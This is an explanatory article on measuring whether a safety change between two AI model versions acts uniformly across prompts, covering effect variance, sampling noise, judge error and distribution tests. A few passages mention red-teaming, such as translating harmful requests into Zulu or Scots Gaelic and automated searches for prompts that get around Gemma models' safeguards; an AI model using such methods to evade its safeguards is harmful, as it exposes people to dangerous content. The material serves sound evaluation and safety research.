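# Comparing harm and refusal distributions between two versions of an AI model

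## What does it mean for a safety change to act uniformly?

Between one version of a large language model and the next, a developer may train the model to decline dangerous requests more reliably, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), or put a filter on the output. To learn whether such a change made the model safer, evaluators send the same prompts to both versions, grade the responses and compare the average grades. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4.

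Very different changes can produce such a difference. Every prompt may have become slightly safer. A few may have become much safer while the rest stayed the same, or some may have become more dangerous while larger gains elsewhere outweighed the loss. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the same possibilities for accuracy gains between model versions, and notes that they can't be distinguished using the aggregate. The statistical methods that can distinguish them come mostly from causal inference, which studies what a treatment does compared with its absence, and from psychometrics, the theory of measuring people with tests.

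A safety change acts uniformly if it changes every prompt's score by the same amount. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a version, what the score measures, which scale to measure the change on, and which prompts to include.

### Versions, judges and scores

A version is everything that shapes the response: the trained model, its system prompt, the filters around it and the settings under which it runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful single-message requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%. Whether Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5 on these prompts therefore depends on the configuration.

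A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports safety evaluations for an October update to models that kept their names. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts. One Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

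*Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three causal inference frameworks, lists the general requirement that a treatment have no multiple or ambiguous versions. Its classic example of a violation is obesity. People reach a high body weight in many ways, so "the effect of obesity on heart disease" does not refer to a single effect. "The effect of the safety training" is ambiguous in the same way if the release also included a larger model and a new system prompt, because the comparison then measures the effect of the whole release.

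The judge is the person, classifier or language model that scores a response. A harm score measures how harmful the response is, a refusal score measures whether the model declined, and a misuse score measures how much the response would help someone who intends to do damage. Evaluators want refusal on harmful prompts but count it as a failure, called over-refusal, on benign ones.

All of these metrics only approximate harm, which *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) defines as the real-world effect on people. The paper also distinguishes harm in a single output, such as a slur, from harm that exists only across many outputs. The sentence "He was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male may. Scores on individual responses capture only the first kind of harm.

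Some judges only decide whether a response is harmful, while others grade how severe the harm is. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators rate 1,250 responses from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). About 11% of the responses scored above zero, most of them at the lowest harmful level, so the average severity was roughly 0.16. A yes-or-no score can miss changes in severity. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that moved responses from more severe to less severe categories of harm, and a yes-or-no score registers only the responses that became harmless.

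The judge's instructions also matter a great deal. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the harmful-response rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve wordings of the judge's prompt. That range is far wider than most differences between versions, so both versions need the same judge with the same instructions.

### The effect on one prompt

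A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so the prompt-level score is an expected value, the average score over all the responses one version could give to one prompt. If harm is scored yes or no, this average is the probability of a harmful response, and a score of 0.10 means that one response in ten would be harmful. Evaluators estimate the score by giving the model the same prompt several times. Cacioli, for instance, asked each model each test question ten times and used the proportion of correct answers, which still has some sampling noise.

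The score depends on both the prompt and the model version, so a label on the prompt alone is a poor substitute. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows that labels for how harmful a prompt looked agreed only weakly with labels for whether the exchange turned out harmful, and could not be used to predict which model would fail.

Write pᵢ(old) and pᵢ(new) for the scores of the two versions on prompt i. The prompt-level effect is the difference:

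τᵢ = pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(old)

A negative effect on a harm score means that the prompt became safer. The average of the τᵢ over all N prompts, τ̄, is the familiar difference between the two averages. The effect variance measures how far the individual effects spread around it:

V = (1/N) Σ (τᵢ − τ̄)²

Under a uniform shift, every τᵢ equals τ̄ and V is zero. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for people who run field experiments, defines equal effects the same way.

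In causal inference, the two scores are called potential outcomes, the outcomes a case would have under each treatment. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About* gives the example of a person who has a mild headache after taking an aspirin but would have had a bad one without it. The effect of the aspirin on her is the difference between the two. We can observe only one of these outcomes, which is why *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) describes causal inference as a missing-data problem.

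The effect of a safety change on one prompt is easier to measure than the effect of a treatment on one patient. An evaluator can send the same prompt to both versions many times and estimate both scores. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) warn in *Causal quartets* that even experiments that give one person both treatments suffer from order effects, since the first treatment may alter the response to the second. A fixed model that starts each conversation afresh has no order effects. The missing-data problem still applies in full when the case is a particular conversation with a particular user, who talked to only one version.

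### Four new versions with the same average

Gelman and colleagues drew four patterns of effects that all average 0.1: a constant effect, mild variation, variation wide enough that some effects are negative, and large effects on a few cases and none on the rest. They also gave the example of a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. That average benefit of 25 percentage points could mean that, among 1,000 patients, the drug saves 250 and makes no difference to the others, or that it saves 350 and kills 100.

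The same construction works for a safety change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts are risky. The old version's harm probability is 0.60 on those and 0.10 on the other 800, so its average is 0.20. Four candidate new versions each lower the average to 0.15.

| New version | Harm probabilities after the change | Prompts that got worse | Effect variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0.55 on the 200 risky prompts, 0.05 on the other 800 | 0 | 0 |
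| Concentrated | 0.10 on 100 risky prompts, still 0.60 on the other 100; 800 unchanged | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Mixed | 0.20 on the 200 risky prompts, 0.40 on 100 others; 700 unchanged | 100 | 0.0385 |
| Swapped | 0.05 on the 200 risky prompts, 0.55 on 200 others, 0.05 on the remaining 600 | 200 | 0.10 |

In the concentrated case, a tenth of the prompts have an effect of −0.50 and the rest have none, so the variance is V = 0.1 × (−0.45)² + 0.9 × (0.05)² = 0.0225. Its square root, 0.15, is the typical distance of a prompt's effect from the average, and is three times the size of the average effect. In the swapped case, this distance is more than six times the size of the average effect.

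A developer deciding whether to release would judge the four cases differently. The equal shift makes nothing worse, but it barely reduces the main problem, since the risky prompts still draw a harmful response more often than not. The concentrated version also makes nothing worse, and it looks like a successful repair of one known weakness. The obvious next step is to find out what separates the 100 repaired prompts from the 100 that the change missed.

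The mixed version cuts harm on the risky prompts by two-thirds overall, the largest improvement so far, but quadruples it on 100 prompts that used to be fairly safe. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 100 prompts are. For example, if they come from people in distress, the developer has good reason to delay the release until it has fixed the model's responses to them. Evidence for Action (2020) makes a similar point about public-health programs, where a positive overall effect can hide differences between groups that would change the recommendation.

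The swapped version is easy to mistake for the equal shift because both have 200 prompts at 0.55 and 800 at 0.05. Their marginal distributions, the scores under each version regardless of which prompt received which, are identical. They differ only in the joint distribution, which pairs each prompt's old and new scores. Under the swapped version, a developer who had placed extra monitoring on the old risky prompts would now be monitoring the wrong ones.

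The effect variance is not enough on its own to decide on a release, because it doesn't show whether prompts became safer or more dangerous. In a different set of prompts, half could improve by 0.20 while the other half became more dangerous by 0.10. The average effect would still be −0.05 and the variance 0.0225, the same as in the concentrated case.

### Equal on which scale?

A prompt with a harm probability of zero cannot fall by 0.05. More generally, "the same amount" can mean the same number of percentage points, the same proportion of the starting value, or the same step in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale with no floor or ceiling, on which equal steps become small changes in probability near 0 and 1. Each reading is a separate hypothesis. In the four-case example, each would take the average from 0.20 to 0.15 by a different path:

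| What is equal across prompts | Risky prompts, from 0.60 | Other prompts, from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| A drop of 0.05 in probability | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A drop of 25% in proportion | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| A drop of about 0.46 in log-odds | 0.49 | 0.066 |

A change that is uniform in one row is uneven in the other two. The equal shift of 0.05 halves the harm on the safer prompts but removes only a twelfth of the harm on the risky ones. The proportional drop has an effect variance of 0.0025 when measured in probability.

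This matters in safety work because many harm scores are near zero. Claude Opus 5's rate of 96.34% leaves an average harm of 3.66%, or 0.0366, which is too small for an equal drop of 0.05. Cacioli found that scores also clustered at the extremes in a knowledge test. Of 2,000 questions, Llama 3 got 906 wrong on all ten tries and 524 right on all ten. Any change had to be an improvement for the first group and a decline for the second, so some unevenness was bound to appear whatever the new version had learned.

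No scale for judging uniformity is neutral, but there are reasons to choose one over another. Probabilities of harm add up to the expected number of harmful responses, which release decisions usually depend on. Proportions suit a filter that catches a quarter of harmful responses regardless of the prompt, because it cuts harm by 25% on every prompt. However, the same filter does not raise harmlessness by an equal proportion, since the harmless rate climbs from 0.40 to 0.55 on the risky prompts and only from 0.90 to 0.925 on the rest. Log-odds treat harm and harmlessness symmetrically but have no finite value at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It is sensible to name the scale before looking at the results, because a later search across scales may well find one on which the change looks uniform.

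### Equal over which prompts?

Every quantity so far is an equally weighted average over 1,000 prompts that somebody chose. Annotators wrote the prompts used by Hu and colleagues to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity, and Hu and colleagues state that such a collection does not estimate how common harm is in ordinary use. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, so the result depends on how much weight each evaluation gets.

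Causal inference distinguishes two average effects. *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2021) defines the sample average effect over the cases in the study, and the population average effect over everyone the study is supposed to represent. The average effect therefore "depends on who is being averaged over", as Gelman and colleagues write.

In the mixed version, suppose that the risky prompts make up 5% of requests in real use instead of 20%, and prompts like the 100 that got worse make up 20% instead of 10%. Average harm is then 0.125 under the old version and 0.165 under the new one. The change therefore reduces average harm on the test set but increases it in use, even though its effect on each prompt is the same in both. Under the equal shift, this cannot happen, because an effect of −0.05 on every prompt averages to −0.05 under any weights. A large part of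 why uniformity matters is that a uniform change has the same average effect on any mixture of the same prompts.

The test set can also change between reports. Anthropic reported an over-refusal rate for Claude Fable 5 on benign child-safety prompts on the consumer site of 0.12% in its July 2026 card and 0.45% in its September 2026 card. In both cards, Anthropic attributes such differences to routine evaluation updates, and the margins of error overlap, so the figures need not conflict. But anyone who took the old version's score from one card and the new version's from the other would be comparing test sets as well as models.

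### Did anything change, did it change equally, and where?

These questions need different evidence. A difference between averages shows that something changed, but harm can also change on many prompts without changing the average. If harm fell by 0.20 on the 200 risky prompts and rose by 0.10 on 400 others, the average would stay at 0.20 even though harm had changed on 600 prompts.

An evaluator can in principle tell whether a safety change affected all prompts equally by estimating the variance of its effect across prompts, without knowing what the prompts contain. To find where the change was concentrated, the evaluator has to group the prompts by topic, language or style of request and compare the average effect in each group. Anthropic did this when it traced most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to prompts about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating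 and targeted violence.

Uneven group averages like these rule out a uniform shift if the differences between them exceed the noise, but equal averages do not establish one. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the swapped case covered five topics, and each topic had 40 of the risky prompts, 40 of those that became dangerous and 120 of the rest. The average effect would be −0.05 in every topic, even though the effects on individual prompts would range from −0.55 to +0.45.

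## How precisely can one prompt's harm or refusal score be measured?

An evaluator needs scores for individual prompts to tell an equal shift from a swap, and each score is an estimate from a limited number of responses. In the four-case example, the old version gives a harmful response to one of the risky prompts 60% of the time. The evaluator sends that prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation, and the judge labels each response harmful or harmless. If the judge labels seven responses harmful, the estimated score is 0.70, although the true score is 0.60.

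An error of this size is ordinary. With K independent responses to a prompt whose harm probability is p, the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/K. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance between the estimate and p. For p = 0.60 and K = 10, it is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 10), or about 0.15, which is three times the effect in the equal-shift case. With a hundred responses, it is still about 0.05, as large as the effect. On one of the safer prompts, where p is 0.10, ten responses include no harmful ones about 35% of the time, so an estimate of zero doesn't mean the prompt is safe.

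### Variance between prompts and within them

Across a whole test set, observed scores vary because some prompts draw more harm than others, and also because responses to the same prompt differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score of a response as s = x + ε, where x is the prompt's expected score and ε is the response's random deviation from it. Since ε averages zero on every prompt, it is uncorrelated with x, and the two variances add up:

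Var(s) = Var(x) + average of Var(ε) over prompts = B + W

B is the variance in scores between prompts, and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. If the evaluator averages K responses per prompt, the random deviations partly cancel, and the within-prompt variance falls from W to W/K. B stays the same because sampling more responses doesn't change how much the prompts differ from one another.

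For yes-or-no scores, *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derives W from the average score μ and B. A prompt with probability p has a within-prompt variance of p − p², and W is the average of this variance across prompts. The average of p is μ and the average of p² is μ² + B, so W = μ − μ² − B. For the old version in the four-case example, μ is 0.20 and B is 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.04, so W = 0.20 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.12.

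| Responses per prompt (K) | Variance between prompts (B) | Sampling noise (W/K) | Noise as a share of observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.0024 | 6% |

With one response per prompt, B and W always add up to μ(1 − μ). The observed variance is 0.16 whether a fifth of the prompts always get harmful responses and the rest never do, or every prompt gets them a fifth of the time. Yes-or-no results from single responses therefore can't show how much scores vary between prompts, no matter how many prompts there are.

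With K ≥ 2 responses per prompt, an evaluator can separate sampling noise from B, the variance of true scores across prompts. If p̂ is a prompt's estimated score, p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of its noise variance. Averaging this over the prompts and subtracting the result from the observed variance of p̂ gives an estimate of B. The same subtraction works on differences between versions.

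Much of the published advice on repeated sampling concerns the average score, for which repetition matters far less than it does for individual prompts' scores. In Miller's example, the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two responses per prompt cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one response, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because B remains. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that noise between repeated runs of a safety benchmark was large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. An evaluator who only wants the average can reasonably spend the budget on more prompts or judges, but this would leave individual prompts' scores very poorly measured.

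### How often repeated responses change the label

Larsen (2026) measured this variation for refusals in *The Instability of Safety*. The study used 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and the seed fixes the random draws. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

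Across the 20 configurations, the label changed at least once on 18.4% of prompts for Gemma 3, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, 27.3% for Llama 3.1 and 27.7% for Qwen 3. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

A flip rate also depends on how many responses the evaluator samples per prompt. A prompt with a 5% chance of compliance will produce both labels in about 23% of sets of five responses and 64% of sets of twenty. The share of prompts on which fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, which is less sensitive to a single odd response, ranged from 6.7% to 12.0%.

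The 20 configurations mix two sources of variation. A model at temperature 0 and the same model at temperature 1 are different versions in the sense used here, since the settings are part of the version. The noise in one version's score comes only from the seeds, so the relevant flip rates are those at a fixed temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
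| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Changing only the seed causes many flips, and more at higher temperatures, although Qwen 3's flip rate levels off early. Llama's flip rate is 23.6% at temperature 1.0, based on five responses per prompt, and 27.3% over all configurations, based on twenty. Because the sample sizes differ, the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much flipping temperature adds.

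Larsen also measured how often a small sample of responses gives the same majority label as a larger one. For Llama 3.1 8B, one label matched the majority of all 20 on 92.5% of prompts, three labels on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, one label matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures overstate how well small samples work for comparing versions, because the majority label is the same whether a prompt's probability is 0.05 or 0.45. In the equal-shift case, every prompt's score falls but no majority label changes.

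Instability also varied widely by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable by the 16-of-20 standard, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Some unevenness between prompts is unavoidable because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the same number of responses gives a less precise score for a borderline prompt than for a clear-cut one. All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are as unstable.

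### Why not test at temperature zero?

One response per prompt may not be enough even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text under all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation between seeds to small differences in how graphics processors round their arithmetic.

A more serious objection is that temperature 0 changes what the evaluator measures. Miller's example is a true-or-false question that the model answers with one word. At temperature 0, a probability of 0.60 becomes 1 and a probability of 0.10 becomes 0. Suppose that harm in the four-case example also depended on one such choice. The old version would then be harmful on all 200 risky prompts and on none of the others. The equal-shift version would get the same results, because its probabilities of 0.55 and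 0.05 round the same way, so the evaluator would miss a real improvement on every prompt. The concentrated version would seem to lower average harm by 0.10, twice the true amount.

Long responses do not round this neatly, but their scores do change. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on a reasoning test called MuSR when it always chose the most probable word, and averaged 29.0% over 50 sampled responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on a code-reasoning test, most of the variance came from differences between responses to the same question (W) at temperature 0.8, and from differences between questions (B) at 0.2. The total stayed about the same, so lowering the temperature had mostly moved variance from W to B. For a safety comparison, it makes more sense to test at the temperature users will get and sample repeated responses.

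### When the judge is wrong

Repeated sampling does nothing about a judge's consistent mistakes. As K grows, the estimated score settles on the rate at which the judge labels responses harmful, and that rate may differ from the rate of harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the relation between the two. Let h be the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and f the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful by mistake. The measured score q is then

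q = h·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (h − f)·p

If h and f are the same for both versions, subtracting one score from the other cancels the added f and leaves (h − f) times the real difference. With h = 0.85 and f = 0.05, a real drop of 0.05 is measured as 0.04. The measured effect is smaller, but a uniform shift still looks uniform.

If the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, the scores can show a change in harm that didn't happen. Suppose the new version is as harmful as the old one but writes its harmful responses in a careful, responsible tone, and the judge now catches only 60% of them. The measured average falls from 0.21 to 0.16. This false improvement is 0.15 on the risky prompts and 0.025 on the rest, so it looks as if the new version was fixed specifically on the risky prompts.

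A judge can also label harmless answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models further on ordinary tasks and then tested their safety with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that flags unsafe responses. Qwen 3 4B's harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. But models trained this way had started answering safety questions with single letters, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. At least part of the rise therefore came from the model losing its ability to answer properly.

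Judges also sometimes label identical responses differently. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for 0.44% of character-for-character identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. With Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, at least 9 of its 81 flips came from the judge alone. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed. Repetition reduces this random inconsistency, but an evaluator who measured it on one model could badly underestimate it on another.

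Two judges can differ by much more. Llama 3.1 70B also labeled the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them. Since most responses were refusals, judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's κ, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved, was 0.62. One judge labeled 5.6% of these responses as full compliance and the other labeled 8.3%.

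The choice of judge can affect the average score more than anything else. Messing had three judges grade 141 responses from four models and found that differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A judge's overall strictness largely cancels when comparing two versions, but disagreements over particular responses may not, because the two versions give different responses.

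### Checking the judge on both versions

To find out whether the judge errs differently on the two versions, people have to label a sample of responses from each without knowing which version wrote them. Harmful responses are usually rare, so it helps to sample separately from those that the judge called harmful and those that it called harmless. In the example of the careful tone, the results would look like this:

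| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge calls harmful | 21% | 16% |
| Share of these that people also call harmful | 81% | 75% |
| Share of the judge's "harmless" responses that people call harmful | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Corrected harm rate | 20% | 20% |

The corrected rate for the new version is 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095 = 0.20, so the apparent improvement disappears. The important labels are those on responses the judge called harmless. If people read 200 of these from each version, they should find about 8 missed harms for the old version and 19 for the new one, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance. A sample of 50 from each would probably be inconclusive.

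Overall agreement between people and the judge is a weaker check. In the example, it is 93% for the old version and 88% for the new one, a modest difference even though the result is completely false. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, compared seven languages and had people check the judge in three of them. In each of the three, one native speaker graded 400 responses without knowing which model or condition they came from. These annotators agreed with the judge on 85% of responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Labeling every condition blind is the right design, but the agreement rates don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient in each language, and a single annotator makes mistakes too.

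### Refusal and harm are different outcomes

Harm is difficult to judge, so some evaluators count refusals instead and treat every other response as harmful, which can greatly overstate harm. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and counted an attempt as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. By this measure, 96.0% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% when a language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing. For one of the tested models, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English.

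*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured refusals and harmful responses in four generations of Google's Gemma models, using an automated search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Gemma 3 failed to refuse 68.7% of these prompts but gave a harmful response to 33.7%. For Gemma 4, the figures were 33.9% and 12.3%. Counting every non-refusal as harmful overstated the rate of harmful responses by a factor of two to three, and by a factor of six to sixteen when Mitra reused prompts developed against one generation on another. Both measures ranked the four generations in the same order, so in this case the choice of measure affected the size of the differences but not their direction.

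Harm and refusal measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model became safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions and measured it after each pass through the data. Between the first and fifth passes, the share of harmful responses fell, which suggests a safer model, but the share of requests the model complied with rose overall, which suggests a less safe one. A model can comply more often and produce fewer harmful responses if it gives safe answers to dangerous questions, which is the aim of OpenAI's safe-completion training. However, a different judge produced each measure, and the small model's responses may have been too incoherent for either judge to grade well. The example is therefore stronger evidence of the risk of relying on one measure than of how the model changed.

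Refusal is easier to recognize than harm. When Mitra had a larger model check 52 responses, the two judges agreed on refusal in 96.2% of cases, but their κ for harm was only 0.15. That κ probably understates agreement on harm in general, because the sample consisted of responses with high harm scores, which left little room for agreement beyond chance. Even so, the larger model rejected 12 of the 46 "harmful" labels.

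A response can also be harmless because the model failed to answer, rather than because it refused. Nawal and colleagues required four small models to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. Of the responses that were not harmful, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% blamed language difficulties or failed to give a usable answer. If such failures keep a model's harm score low, the score could rise when a new version writes better Hindi, even if that version is no more willing to help with harmful requests. Evaluators can detect this by labeling refusal, harm and whether the response makes sense separately.

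## Has the distribution of scores changed at all?

The weakest claim an evaluator can test, after estimating every prompt's score under both versions, is that the distribution of scores changed. The evaluator tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two marginal distributions are the same, meaning that the same share of prompts scores below 0.10, or below any other value, under both versions. This test can detect changes that leave the average unchanged. In the earlier example, where harm fell on the 200 risky prompts and rose on 400 others, the share of prompts scoring 0.10 or less would drop from 80% to 40%.

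### Three distances between distributions

Write F(x) for the share of prompts that score x or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two versions' shares at any score:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

In the four-case example, the old version scores 0.10 on 800 prompts and 0.60 on 200. The equal shift moves the 800 prompts to 0.05, so at a score of 0.07, F is 0.80 for the new version and zero for the old one, and D = 0.80. The concentrated version has 900 prompts at 0.10 instead of 800, so D = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. For the mixed version, the gap is widest between 0.40 and 0.60, where F is 1 for the new version and 0.80 for the old one, so D = 0.20.

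The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap over all scores instead of taking its maximum:

W₁ = ∫ |F_old(x) − F_new(x)| dx

An evaluator can also calculate it by sorting each version's scores and averaging the absolute differences between scores of the same rank.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two observations are. It compares similarity within each version to similarity between them:

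MMD = E k(old, old′) + E k(new, new′) − 2 E k(old, new)

Here E is the average over randomly drawn observations. The MMD values below use the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/0.02), which treats scores as similar if they are within about 0.1 of each other.

| New version | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Concentrated | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mixed | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
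| Swapped | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, depends on how many prompts cross some score, not on how far they move, so it would still be 0.80 if every score had fallen by only 0.01. It works well when many scores move in the same direction but detects rare changes poorly. If only 1% of prompts changed, from never drawing a harmful response to always drawing one, D could not exceed 0.01.

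The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far scores move, so it suits changes that are large on a few prompts. It is never smaller than the difference between the averages. For the mixed version, the distance is 0.07 and the average fell by 0.05, so some prompts must have become more dangerous. If none had, the score at every rank would have fallen or stayed the same, and the two numbers would be equal. The two numbers can also be equal when some prompts get worse. Under the swapped version, 200 prompts did, and the distance is exactly 0.05.

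The kernel determines which differences the MMD detects. If the kernel is the product a × b, the MMD is the squared difference between the averages, which is 0.0025 in all four cases. The main advantage of the MMD is that it also works on data with no natural order, such as text.

These values assume the scores are known exactly. With ten responses per prompt, sampling noise blurs both distributions, and D falls to about 0.20 for the equal shift and the swapped version, 0.12 for the mixed version and 0.09 for the concentrated one. With a single yes-or-no response per prompt, D is 0.05 in all four cases, because the average determines a distribution with two possible values. The evaluator also needs the same number of responses per prompt from both versions, because estimates from ten responses are more spread out than estimates from fifty, and this difference can make two copies of the same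 model look different.

### How large a distance could arise by chance?

For two sets of 1,000 scores, the textbook threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D at the 5% level is about 0.06. This threshold assumes that ties between scores are rare and that the two sets are independent. But ties are common when each score comes from ten yes-or-no responses, because only eleven scores are possible, and the two sets are usually not independent, because both versions answer the same prompts.

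A permutation test needs neither assumption. The evaluator calculates the distance, randomly exchanges the labels "old" and "new" among the data, and calculates the distance again. After B such relabelings, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of relabelings with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

If 9 of 999 relabelings produce a distance at least as large as the real one, p is 0.01. If the versions do not differ, the labels are arbitrary, so the real distance should be typical of those produced by relabeling.

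When both versions answered the same prompts, the evaluator should shuffle the version labels only within each prompt. If the two versions behave the same way on a prompt, their twenty responses to it come from one distribution, and any split into two groups of ten was as likely as the real one. Shuffling labels across the whole test set would sometimes assign more responses to risky prompts to one version than the other, which never happens in the real comparison, so it would overstate the differences that chance can produce.

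Shuffling labels across prompts rather than within them can make a real change considerably harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator compares the old version with a copy of itself, using ten responses per prompt. Shuffling within prompts gives the difference between averages a standard error of about 0.005, from sampling noise alone. Shuffling across prompts gives about 0.010, because it adds the variance between prompts. A real improvement of 0.015 would be three standard errors when shuffling within prompts, which is clear evidence, but only one and a half when shuffling across them.

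Comparing a version with itself is also a good check on the procedure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and uses it to measure how much apparent change is noise. If a test at the 5% level detects a change in much more than 5% of these comparisons, something other than the model is changing, such as the judge. When a test detects no change between two different versions, Kaplan also reports how large a change it could have missed, which matters because a small evaluation can miss even a large change.

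### Testing while the data come in

Many evaluators look at the results after each batch of prompts and stop once p falls below 0.05. Each look is another opportunity for a false alarm, so the overall rate can rise well above 5%. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this problem with a test based on betting. Their audit works as follows:

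1. Both versions answer the next prompt, and a judge gives each response a behavior score between 0 and 1.
2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training favors high numbers for scores typical of the old version and low numbers for scores typical of the new one.
3. The betting score for the prompt is S = 1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score).
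4. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by S after each prompt.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the audit stops and reports a change. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores and the audit continues.

If the two distributions are equal, φ has the same average under both, so S averages 1 and the bettor cannot expect to gain. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes large winnings in such a fair game as evidence against the null hypothesis. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that this kind of guarantee also holds when the auditor chooses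 new prompts based on earlier results.

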